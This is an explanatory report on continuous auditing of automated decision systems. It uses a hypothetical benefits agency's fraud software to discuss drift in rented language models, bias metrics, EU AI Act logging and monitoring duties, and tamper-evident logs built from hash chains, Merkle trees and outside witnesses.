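# Continuous auditing of automated decision systems: what logs, outcome records and whistleblowers can and cannot establish

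## What is a continuous audit, and what must it establish?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, decisions about people, using fixed rules or a model trained on past cases. Welfare offices use such systems to choose whom to investigate for fraud, and employers use them to shortlist applicants. The provider is the organisation that builds the system or supplies the model inside it, and the deployer is the one that uses it to decide about people. In an audit, an auditor checks the system against a stated standard and reports to someone who can question the result and act on it. In a continuous audit, the auditor repeats the check while the system runs, on a schedule or whenever something relevant changes.

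A test before launch covers the system only as it was then. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), the incoming data can later shift, people can adapt to the system's outputs, and users can find purposes that nobody tested. Auditors call the resulting change in the system's behaviour "drift". Companies also have reasons to launch quickly, which makes the problem worse.

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 120,000 claims a year and runs each one through fraud-detection software bought from an outside company. The company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The software flags 7,200 claims (6%) as suspect, and the agency suspends payment on all of them. Some of those claimants have done nothing wrong. Their cases are false flags, but nobody knows which cases these are when the agency suspends payment.

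### Audits and their neighbours

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation. Independence separates an audit from monitoring, which is the operator's own ongoing measurement. If the agency's fraud team charts the weekly number of flags, it is monitoring. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, separates the two by department in its guide *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (September 2025). Operational managers and the compliance and risk staff who challenge them do the monitoring. Internal auditors test whether that monitoring works and run checks of their own.

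Auditing and monitoring are hard to keep separate in practice, because the people doing each want the same data and often the same software. In a chapter of the accounting research collection *Continuous Auditing* (Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi, 2018), Nancy Bumgarner and Miklos Vasarhelyi describe the traditional objection that an auditor who does the monitoring becomes part of the control system and is no longer independent of it. They think the profession needs a more flexible idea of independence. That may suit a billing department, but a claimant whose payment has stopped has more reason to care who set the alarm thresholds.

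The other half of the definition, the stated standard, is often missing. Four British regulators, responsible for competition, finance, data protection and communications, reviewed the field in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022). They counted many activities as audits, from reading governance documents to testing outputs to inspecting a system's inner workings. Outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation, they found few specific rules and no check on auditors' quality. They concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards can give advice but not assurance. At the benefits agency, an auditor with no standard could report that 6% of claims led to a suspension, but whether that rate is acceptable would remain a matter of opinion.

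Impact assessments and investigations are easy to confuse with audits. An impact assessment is mostly a forecast. Before the system goes live, the deployer sets out whom it could affect, how badly, and what would reduce the damage. An audit can later compare that forecast with what the system did. An investigation starts from a suspicion that something has already gone wrong, whereas a continuous audit runs whether or not anyone has complained. Investigators often have legal powers to demand documents and testimony, and they may carry out an audit as part of their work. For example, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum cites Australia's competition regulator, which inspected the algorithms of the hotel-comparison site Trivago and found that the rankings favoured hotels paying it higher commissions.

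The terminology is unsettled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers "assurance" to "audit" for ongoing evaluation aimed at improvement, on the grounds that "audit" suggests something retrospective and punitive. But accountants have used "continuous audit" for ongoing work since the 1980s.

### From ledgers to models

The idea of continuous auditing began with databases. *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 1989) proposed embedded audit modules, code placed inside an application to capture information for auditors while it runs. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991) described a working system at AT&T Bell Laboratories, built for AT&T's internal auditors.

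Vasarhelyi (1996), in *The CPAS / CCM experiences*, explains how it worked on telephone billing. The audit system took copies of reports that the billing software already produced and sent them to a separate workstation, so that it did not interfere with the billing itself. There it extracted simple measurements, such as the number of bills due, the number held back because of serious errors, and the dollars billed. It compared each with a standard and raised an alarm when a figure went over. It also tested relationships among the measurements. In simplified form, one of them was:

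dollars billed = value of invoices received − value of invoices rejected for errors ± change in the value of invoices held back

If the two sides differed by more than a set tolerance, the auditors knew that money had gone missing or that the system had counted some of it twice. Alarms came in four grades, from faults in the audit system itself up to a crisis for top management. Tests that auditors normally ran once a year could now run every day.

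As late as 2018, Chan and colleagues called adoption of continuous auditing nominal and noted that nobody had yet studied empirically whether it produced better audits. Their collection does describe some serious trials. At Siemens, researchers built a tool that compared the control settings of the company's business software with an approved baseline every night. Follow-up work suggested that a computer could check about 62% of the controls in an audit plan that the company had been working through every 18 to 24 months. Other items, such as whether adequate documentation existed, involved judgments of quality that are harder to check by comparing settings.

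Information-systems researchers extended the idea to AI in 2022. They described a support system for auditors that automatically checks an AI system against relevant norms and standards in near real time, and they found few existing tools suited to this.

Much of the method carries over from accounting. The auditor can fix the criteria in advance, examine every decision instead of a sample, and concentrate on the exceptions. The auditor can also set a different frequency for each check. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed and as yet untested framework, distinguishes constant monitoring, calendar reviews, scheduled attempts to challenge the system's controls, and reassessments triggered by particular events. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends matching the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes, adjusted for risk.

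The balancing equation does not carry over. The agency's books can balance, with every claim received either paid, refused or suspended, even when hundreds of the suspensions are mistakes. No sum over the agency's records gives the right decision for a particular claimant. That decision may come months later, on appeal, or not at all.

Auditing by exception also becomes riskier. In accounting, the auditor presumes that the controls are working if the system raises no alarm. Some accounting tools learn what is normal from past transactions, on the assumption that new ones should look like those auditors have already approved. If fraud flags were audited this way, a bias in last year's decisions would become part of this year's benchmark, and a system that kept making the same mistakes at the same rate would raise no alarm.

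### Who must answer, and for what

An audit is useful only if somebody has to respond to it. The standard account of accountability comes from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

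Many practices called accountability fail this test. If the agency published its source code and monthly flag rates, it would be transparent, which Bovens considers an important precondition for accountability. But no particular forum would have to examine the material or be able to demand an explanation. Consultation also fails, because it gathers opinions before a decision, while accountability examines conduct after the fact. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences is enough, even if nobody is penalised, and the consequences may be informal or come from someone other than the forum. For example, an audit office typically cannot force an agency to change, but parliament can put pressure on the minister, who can put pressure on the agency.

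This arrangement works less well for automated systems because the actor may not understand its own conduct. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum points out that developers usually know more about a system than the organisations using it, which in turn know more than regulators or the people affected. The agency could therefore be willing to explain itself to a parliamentary committee but unable to say why its software flagged a given claim. An audit is one way to get that knowledge to the forum.

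A forum needs knowledge of several different kinds. The political scientist Johan Olsen, whom *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, includes in accountability both "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". For an automated decision system, a complete claim has five parts:

1. What happened in one case. On what date did the software flag this claimant, using which data and which version of the model, and did an official review the flag before payment stopped?
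2. Whether there is a pattern. One wrong suspension could be a clerical slip. A high rate of suspensions in one district, or among one group, calls for another explanation.
3. Whether people were harmed. A suspension that the agency lifts the next morning is a different matter from one that leads to an eviction.
4. Whether the system caused the harm. The claimant might have lost the payment anyway, under the old paper procedure or through an official's own mistake.
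5. Who knew. If managers had seen the error rate in March and left the software running until September, they have more to answer for than managers who had no warning.

Each part needs its own evidence. An auditor can establish a clear pattern in the flags without knowing whether any claimant missed a rent payment. Proof that one claimant suffered a severe loss does not establish a pattern, because the loss may have happened to nobody else.

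The evidence comes mainly from audit logs, impact traces and insider reports. An audit log is a time-ordered record of the system's inputs, versions and outputs, and of the points where people intervened. Its quality depends on what *Can AI be Auditable?* calls auditability, which is whether the data, decisions and processes are available, accessible and traceable. Some of the material for a log may already exist. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) examines what practitioners already monitor, with the aim of using the same measures in audits. An impact trace links a decision to what happened to the person afterwards, such as an appeal, a complaint or a change in health. An insider report is a warning from someone who works for or with the organisation, and it may go to a manager, an authority or the public. A reporting channel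 is the procedure for receiving, investigating and answering such warnings.

### A ratio that passes

Looking for a pattern means choosing a measure, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose the agency's claimants fall into two groups.

| Group | Claims | Flagged | Share flagged | Share not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80,000 | 4,000 | 5% | 95% |
| Y | 40,000 | 3,200 | 8% | 92% |
| Both | 120,000 | 7,200 | 6% | 94% |

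The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the rate of the most favoured group. It is a common measure, and New York City's audit law for hiring software uses it. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from employment selection, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. At the agency, the favourable decision is to leave a claim unflagged. Group Y's impact ratio is therefore 0.92/0.95, or about 0.97, so the software passes.

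Yet the software flags group Y 1.6 times as often as group X. At group X's rate it would have flagged 2,000 of group Y's claims instead of 3,200, which means 1,200 fewer suspensions a year. This difference barely affects the ratio because most people in both groups get the favourable decision. The software could flag up to 24% of group Y, nearly five times group X's rate, without the ratio falling below 0.8 (0.76/0.95 = 0.8). In hiring, where the favourable decision is the rare one, the same percentages would fail the test. If an employer shortlisted 8% of one group and 5% of another, the ratio would be 0.05/0.08, or 0.63, well below 0.8.

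So a four-fifths test on unflagged claims is a poor standard for a fraud system, and an auditor who reported only the 0.97 would mislead the forum. The 1.6 shows that the software treats the groups differently, but not how many of the extra 1,200 flags were false.

### The European Union's timetable

In the European Union, part of the standard will come from the AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list that includes recruitment and access to public benefits, or because it serves a safety function as part of a regulated product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies the high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late.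 According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published one of the standards, on quality management. Systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the invented agency were in the EU, its software counted as high-risk, and the software's design stayed much the same, the agency could keep suspending payments until August 2030 without having to meet the duties.

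## When does an audit result go out of date?

The benefits agency's software could pass an audit in January and behave quite differently by June, sometimes without anyone editing its code.

An audit result can go out of date because the mix of claimants changes. If next year's 120,000 claims were split equally between group X, which has a 5% flag rate, and group Y, which has an 8% rate, the same software would flag 7,800 claims instead of 7,200. An audit that had reported only the overall rate of 6% would no longer be accurate, though separate rates for each group would still be correct.

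Staff can also start using the flags for new purposes. If the fraud team used them to choose whose homes to visit, a false flag would harm a claimant more than a late payment would, and no auditor would have examined that harm. Changes in habit are harder to notice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises workshops held by the US standards institute NIST, where one participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", the way people change their behaviour as they use a system. For example, officials who once read a file carefully before upholding a suspension may come to trust the flag and read less carefully.

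An audit result can also go out of date when the agency changes the system's settings. Fraud software often scores each claim and flags those above a threshold. If the agency lowered the threshold until the software flagged 8% of claims, it would add 2,400 suspensions, all on claims with lower scores than those flagged before. If claims with lower scores are less likely to be fraudulent, a larger share of the added flags will be wrong. The error rate that the auditor measured would no longer apply, even though the model is the same.

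The system's own decisions can also distort the data it later learns from. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* warns that such feedback loops can amplify bias. If the agency investigates only flagged claims, and confirms fraud in the same share of them in both groups, its records will show 1.6 times as many frauds per claim in group Y, because the software flags that group 1.6 times as often. A new version trained on those records could learn that group Y is riskier, regardless of how much fraud the unchecked claims contain.

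An auditor looking for this needs to know who belongs to which group, but European law restricts the use of data on matters such as ethnicity. A provision in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, allows deployers to use such data in exceptional cases to detect certain serious biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. It does not require them to check for these biases. Deployers that use this exception must show that other data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

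Finally, the provider can replace the model.

### What happened to four audited models

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same audit three times over 13 months on large language models, the text-generating models that organisations rent from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Each model read a startup's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same and the profiles differed only in the founder's university and in the founder's name, which signalled gender and one of six origins. The audit compared Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, as elite universities, with Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

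Each model judged 216 different profiles 25 times each, for a total of 5,400 requests per run. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. The second round, in September 2026, covered the only one of them that remained, the successors of all four, and a model from a fifth provider, Anthropic. A third round in October 2026 used six pitches from different industries and brought the total to 248,400 requests.

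The figures below show what happened to the original four. The premium is how much more founders with an elite education received on average. The figure in brackets is the premium divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts varied.

| Model audited in 2025 | What happened to it | Premium in 2025 | Successor's premium in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available; OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027 | €16,950 (0.47) | €24,987 (0.34) |
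| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down in June 2026 | €32,141 (0.42) | €21,051 (0.41) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Its host, Together AI, withdrew the service Facchini had used in May 2026 | €31,421 (0.24) | €75,055 (0.77) |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 | €24,084 (0.23) | €19,691 (0.51) |

The premium appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch. Across the six pitches and six models of October 2026, it passed the statistical test in 33 of 36 combinations, and all three failures came from OpenAI's newer model. The premium's size was much less stable. Between Mistral's old and new models, it fell in euros but more than doubled in standardised form, because the new model's amounts varied less.

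DeepSeek's elite advantage changed form. Among founders who got funding, it fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at them would have reported a large improvement. But the gap in the chance of getting funded had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points. Facchini cites a similar case from ride-sharing. After the platforms changed what drivers could see of a request, researchers no longer found discrimination at the request stage, but they did find it in cancellations after drivers had accepted.

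GPT-4.1 was the only model that Facchini could test under the same name a year apart. With byte-for-byte identical prompts, its elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37 on the standardised scale, and an advantage for French names over white American ones disappeared. A repeat five weeks later gave 0.38, which suggests that the fall was more than ordinary variation between runs. A joint test of nine effects also makes it fairly clear that the overall pattern changed (p = 0.005). It is much less clear which biases changed, because no single effect passed a stricter test that treated the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of requests, as the independent observations.

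### Who decides when the evidence expires

Facchini distinguishes two ways in which a rented model changes. In "version drift", the provider keeps the same model but changes the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings around it. For example, Anthropic brought back its model Fable 5 in July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. In "product drift", the provider retires the model or serves a different one under the same name. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, so a customer who looked only at the model's answers would have missed the announcement. Facchini suspects version drift in GPT-4.1 but cannot rule out that the model was replaced without notice.

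Customers may get little warning before a model is retired. In the public policies that Facchini examined, OpenAI and Mistral promised six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, Anthropic 60 days, Together AI two to three weeks, and Google none for stable versions. In the cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral each gave only three months. OpenAI's policy allows less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the standard contracts guaranteed a stable model. New York City, by comparison, lets employers rely on an audit of hiring software for up to a year.

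In Facchini's theory of "evidence anchoring", how long an audit result stays useful depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. The elite premium seems to belong to the class, perhaps because the models learned from similar data, but it was measured on particular models that providers can change. Facchini therefore suggests auditing successive models as a class, or requiring providers to give notice of changes, keep fixed versions stable and identify the model behind every response.

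A regulator who audited the class could learn that the next model will probably favour elite founders, but not by how much, because the standardised premium ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 across the 16 runs. A regulator with a numerical limit would still have to test the model in use.

All of this comes from one simulated task with invented founders, and a preference for elite universities is not necessarily unfair. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data. Three of the four successors were tested a year after the models they replaced, so differences in their results could reflect the passage of time as well as the change of model. Each model had only one repeat run, which is too few to show how much results normally vary. But three of the four audited models were no longer available in the same way a year later, and that is clear without statistics. The theory also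 does not cover a model the deployer runs on its own machines. If the benefits agency's fraud software works that way, the agency decides when the model changes.

### By the calendar or by events

The NIST workshops did not settle how often to re-test. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Facchini recommends re-auditing whenever the model changes rather than at fixed intervals.

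The agency suspends about 600 payments a month. If the provider replaces the model at a random point in the year and the auditor comes only once a year, the new model will run for an average of six months before anyone tests it. The agency will suspend about 3,600 payments in that time, compared with about 300 if the auditor checked monthly.

But an event can only trigger an audit if somebody notices it. Nobody announced whatever happened to GPT-4.1, and a gradual change in the claimants has no specific date. I think it makes sense to run a small automated check on a regular schedule and a fuller audit after particular events.

 

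| Trigger | What to test | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or a redirect to another model | The new version on the old test cases, before it decides real claims | Cases, prompt wording, settings, threshold and scoring rules |
| Deprecation notice | The outgoing and incoming models side by side, while both still run | The same, plus the date of the test |
| Moved threshold | Flags in each group at the old and new thresholds | Model version and the set of claims |
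| New population, such as another district or benefit | Error rates among the new claimants and the existing ones | Model version, threshold and the definition of a false flag |
| Jump in complaints | A sample of the decisions behind the complaints | The definition of a complaint, the ways of making one, and the count per suspension |

The last column matters because a change in the measurement can look like a change in the system. If the agency puts a complaint button on its website, complaints may double while the software makes the same mistakes as before. How badly formatted answers are handled can also affect the result. In Facchini's study, 251 responses broke the required format, and in one model's run they clustered by type of founder and by hour. Discarding them would have slightly raised the estimated premium, so Facchini recovered them all under one fixed rule.

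Repeating the same test can still mislead an auditor if every case in it has the same correct answer. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and reported a steep fall in its ability to recognise prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". The behaviour had changed, but neither version could reliably tell primes from composites. An auditor who tested the agency's software only on honest claims would make the same mistake, since software that flagged nobody would get a perfect score.

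A fixed set of cases also becomes less representative as the claimants change. The agency's auditor could keep one fixed set and also draw a fresh sample of real claims for each audit. If results change only on the fresh sample, the likely cause is a change in the claims. A change in results on the fixed set means that the software or its settings have changed.

### The monitoring duty in Article 72

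Article 72 of the EU AI Act makes providers of high-risk AI systems responsible for monitoring them after they go on the market. Providers must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. They must actively collect and analyse data on each AI system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement agencies.

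The provider must base all this on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. Under the Act, the European Commission originally had to adopt a binding template and a list of required elements by February 2026. In July 2026 the European Union replaced this requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Article 72 therefore doesn't list the plan's contents in detail, but to meet the duty, a plan would at least need to cover which data the provider will collect, from whom, and how it will use them to check compliance.

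This is monitoring rather than an audit, and the provider may lack the most useful data. The benefits agency, not the software company, knows which suspensions it later reversed, and under Article 72 deployers "may" supply data but are not required to.

Under the amended Article 25, a provider that builds on someone else's model must have a written agreement with the supplier covering the information, technical access and help it needs to comply, and a breach can lead to a fine. But Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to the underlying model, so the provider would have to negotiate one.

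### Is constant re-testing worth the cost?

Participants in the NIST workshops complained about the cost of comprehensive monitoring, the shortage of qualified staff and how quickly vendors release new versions. One participant described waiting months for approval of even low-risk studies. A small agency that had to commission a full audit after every software update might reasonably stop installing updates, including ones that fix errors.

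Much of the re-testing can be quick and automated, however. One of Facchini's runs, with 5,400 requests to Anthropic's model, took a little over an hour. Once an auditor has built the test cases, a computer can repeat them after each update, and people need to get involved only when the results change. For an urgent security fix, the agency could install the update first and run the test the same day.

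Checking whether the flags were right takes the most work. Rao and colleagues report that correct answers for live cases are often late, costly or unavailable. An automated re-run cannot supply them, so someone at the agency has to reopen the files. It makes sense to save that work for changes that could affect many people, and for a modest random sample between those changes, because the automated cases can reveal only the kinds of error that their designers thought to include.

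A test repeated often enough will sometimes raise an alarm by chance, so frequent testing requires special statistical methods. A provider that knows the test cases can also tune its software to pass them. Workshop participants raised this worry, citing Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. The auditor can keep the frozen cases secret, but every test of a rented model sends them to the provider's servers.

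## What can a log of decisions prove?

Suppose the benefits agency suspends a claimant's payment in March, the provider replaces the model in June, and a tribunal hears the claimant's appeal in October. By then, nobody can rerun the claim on the original model, so the tribunal depends on what the agency recorded when it suspended the payment.

Say the claim was the 20,000th of the year's 120,000. To reconstruct the decision, the tribunal would need a log entry like this one:

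| Part of the entry | For claim 20,000 | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Scored on 3 March at 02:10, payment stopped at 11:05 | Shows which rules applied, and whether anyone could have reviewed the flag first |
| Input | The data the software received, including a monthly income of 4,150 | If someone corrects the claimant's file later, the original error disappears from it |
| Model and rule version | Model 4.2, with the rules of 1 February | Another version might score the same claim differently |
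| Threshold | 0.70 | Managers can move it without touching the model |
| Output | A score of 0.74, and therefore a flag | Shows how close the case was |
| Human action | An official opened the file for 40 seconds and upheld the flag | Helps to distinguish a real review from a formality |

An auditor could learn things from this entry that the suspension letter would not show. For example, if the agency lowered the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 in February, a payment stopped in March for a score of 0.74 would have gone through in January.

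Logs for systems built on language models need to include more. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) add the prompt template, the settings that control how long and varied the answers are, and the sources the system retrieves information from. They ask for enough detail to tell when a change in configuration could explain a change in results, but not for every minor setting.

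The version number identifies the model, but to run the claim again an auditor also needs a working copy of model 4.2, which the provider may have withdrawn.

### Records around the decision

The cause of a bad decision may be much older than the log entry. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) therefore proposes keeping records of all four stages of the process: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them afterwards. At the agency, these records would include the contract with the provider, the reasons for choosing the training data, the test results, the instructions to staff and the findings of earlier audits.

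Cobbe and colleagues take this idea from English administrative law, under which judges generally ask whether a public body followed a proper process rather than whether it reached the right result. The decision-maker must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and cannot hand the whole decision to someone else. An outsider can check much of this without understanding how the model works. For example, if the law forbids the agency to consider nationality and the log lists nationality as an input, a court does not need to know how much weight the model gave it. The check is weaker when a permitted input stands in for a forbidden one, as a postcode can for ethnicity even when ethnicity is not in the log.

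Cobbe and colleagues argue that logs should record what people and software actually do, because this often differs from the official procedure. The agency's manual might require an official to study every flag before payment stops, but the entry for claim 20,000 shows that the official looked at the flag for 40 seconds. They also warn that incomplete records can mislead investigators about the cause of an error. If the agency logged only scores, a wrong suspension would look like the model's fault even if a clerk had mistyped the income.

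The log also needs to identify the people who approved the system. Ojewale and colleagues record management decisions alongside technical events, including approvals, waivers of the normal controls, and formal statements that someone has met a requirement. Each entry lists the person responsible, the reasons and the limits. In their invented example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators can use the log to look up which version was running, who had allowed the bank to offer it to more customers, and on what conditions. Without such a log, they would have to search through emails, configuration files and software tools, and ask people what they remember.

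If a system records everything, reviewers can miss the important records among millions of trivial ones. Cobbe and colleagues add that a detailed log of decisions about vulnerable people endangers those people, because it could leak or attract police interest.

### What the AI Act requires

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU's AI Act, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must help the provider and the deployer monitor it.

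For most systems, Article 12 does not list what a log entry must contain. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This minimum would not apply to the agency's fraud software, so Article 12 does not specifically require the log to name the official who upheld a flag. It also does not require logs to be hard to alter.

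The Act sets a minimum storage period for logs in two other articles. Article 19, as reproduced on the website of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep the logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Paragraph 6 on the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives deployers the same duty for logs under their control. When the European Union postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, it left the wording of all three articles unchanged. But it gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the power to order operators under its direct supervision to retain data, and to fine them for supplying misleading information.

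Keeping a log for six months may not be long enough. The agency could delete the March entry in September, a month before the tribunal hearing. It would have to argue that six months suited the purpose of a system whose decisions people can appeal. That would be difficult, but the evidence would already be gone.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, forbids organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German data-protection site datenschutz-notizen, describes the six months as a "legal baseline" for storage, but both articles of the Act let other law, especially data-protection law, override it. An agency that keeps its logs for five years and one that deletes them after six months can therefore both claim to be following the rules. *A view from Brussels*, from the International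 Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reported in June 2026 that the Commission and the European data-protection authorities were preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together, with a final version possible by the end of the year.

### Making later changes visible

A log is not reliable evidence if people can quietly edit it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% said their organisation recorded information about the system automatically, and only 15% thought it was failing to record something it should. But 16% reported problems in the records, such as missing details and inconsistencies, and 23 people said employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One described colleagues making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance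 targets, then reversing the changes after the audit.

The respondents came from an online panel, and the researchers did not inspect any logs. The 16% therefore includes only problems that someone had noticed. Still, the audit story shows what a good log has to prevent.

The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 64-character code called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing one digit of the claimant's income produces a completely different one. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a practical way to create two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who holds the hash of an entry can therefore tell whether the agency has changed the entry since the hash was made.

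It would be inconvenient to hold 120,000 separate hashes, so Ojewale and colleagues link them in a chain. In their free software, each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

hash 1 = H(entry 1, a fixed starting value)

hash 2 = H(entry 2, hash 1)

and so on, up to

hash 120,000 = H(entry 120,000, hash 119,999)

The last hash depends on all the entries and their order. If someone changes the score in entry 20,000 or deletes the entry, an auditor who recalculates the chain will find a mismatch at that point.

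But the agency runs the log, and it could change entry 20,000 and recalculate its hash and the 100,000 after it. A computer can do this in less than a second. The agency could also cut off the end of the log. In both cases, the auditor would find a consistent chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculating the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but this is only true if the auditor already has the latest hash from somewhere the agency cannot reach. They do recommend strengthening the log with outside timestamping services.

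A chain is also an awkward way to prove that it contains a particular entry. To connect entry 20,000 to the final hash, the claimant's lawyer would need the 100,000 entries after it, which concern other people. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, solves this. The agency hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and then does the same with the results. The 120,000 hashes become 60,000, then 30,000, and after 17 rounds only one remains, called the root.

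To prove that entry 20,000 is in the tree, the agency gives the lawyer the entry and 17 other hashes, one from each round. The lawyer hashes the entry, hashes the result together with the first of the 17, and repeats this with each remaining hash in order. If the final result matches the root, the entry was in the tree. The proof needs 17 hashes because 120,000 is more than 2¹⁶ (65,536) but less than 2¹⁷ (131,072). At 32 bytes each, they take up 544 bytes. If the agency had twice as many claims, the proof would need only one more hash.

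Finally, the agency publishes the root, for instance in an official gazette. After that, it cannot alter any entry in the tree without contradicting the published root. It can still alter entries before publication, so it should publish often. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that links the roots in a chain by including the hash of the previous signed statement in each new one. The prototype puts 100,000 records into a tree and signs the root in 97 milliseconds on an Apple computer. At that speed, the agency could easily publish a root every day. Someone who altered records before an audit and changed them back afterwards would then leave a trace of both changes.

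Hashes can also ease the conflict with data protection, up to a point. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, and the detailed records in a separate store with stricter access. Once the time for appeals had passed, the agency could delete the details without breaking the chain. But nobody can recover the original data from a hash, so nobody could reconstruct the decision after the deletion.

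Beshane points out that hashing alone doesn't keep data confidential when it has few possible values. Anyone who has the hash of a monthly income could hash every plausible income and see which result matches. The agency can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each record before hashing it.

### Why the log needs outside witnesses

A published root is useful only if everyone sees the same one. The agency could keep two logs, one with all 7,200 suspensions and another in which 700 of them appear as ordinary payments. It could give claimants proofs from the complete log and send the auditor the root of the false one. Every proof would be valid, and the auditor would report a suspension rate of 5.4% instead of 6%.

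An outside witness can expose an agency that keeps two histories of its decisions. The witness receives each root from the agency, stores it, and compares it with the roots that auditors and claimants hold. If two different roots for the same period both carry the agency's digital signature, either the agency has kept two histories or someone else has used its signing key. The witness could be the national audit office or a claimants' charity, and having several is safer, since the agency might persuade one to stay quiet. Witnesses don't need to see any claimant's data, because they compare only the roots, which are 32 bytes long and contain nothing readable.

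Beshane cites a public system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, which logs the security certificates of websites. It uses signed roots and has a way to check that each new version of a log extends the old one. Beshane's own prototype has no witness, so it cannot stop an operator with the signing key from showing different histories to different people, or from restoring an older copy of the log that is valid but lacks the latest entries.

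### When the software may confirm a decision

These methods protect only the entries that reach the log. Suppose the agency's software stops a payment and sends the letter immediately, while the log entry waits in the server's memory. If the server crashes before saving the entry, the claimant has lost the payment and the agency has no record of why. Beshane argues that engineers can guarantee a record will survive a crash only if the system saves it before confirming the decision, which causes a delay.

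The prototype, which Beshane published in August 2026, shows the choice in a signed receipt for each decision. The receipt contains the record's hash, its sequence number, and a mark showing whether it has been saved. In the safer modes, the software confirms the decision only after the operating system reports that the data is in storage. In the fast mode, the receipt marks the record as not yet durable. If saving fails, the system stops instead of skipping to the next number, because a gap would later be hard to tell from a deleted record. If the same request arrives twice, the system returns the original decision without creating a second entry.

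In the main test, the prototype handled about 27,193 requests a second in the fast mode and about 242 in the safer modes, while the typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. The slowdown would matter to a very busy online service, but at 242 requests a second, the agency could record all 120,000 of the year's decisions in just over eight minutes. A real system would be slower, because Beshane tested only one simple rule on one computer without a network, but the agency has plenty of time to spare.

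Receipts would also help claimants if the agency printed one on each suspension letter. A claimant could then demand the matching record, and the agency could not plausibly deny that the record had existed.

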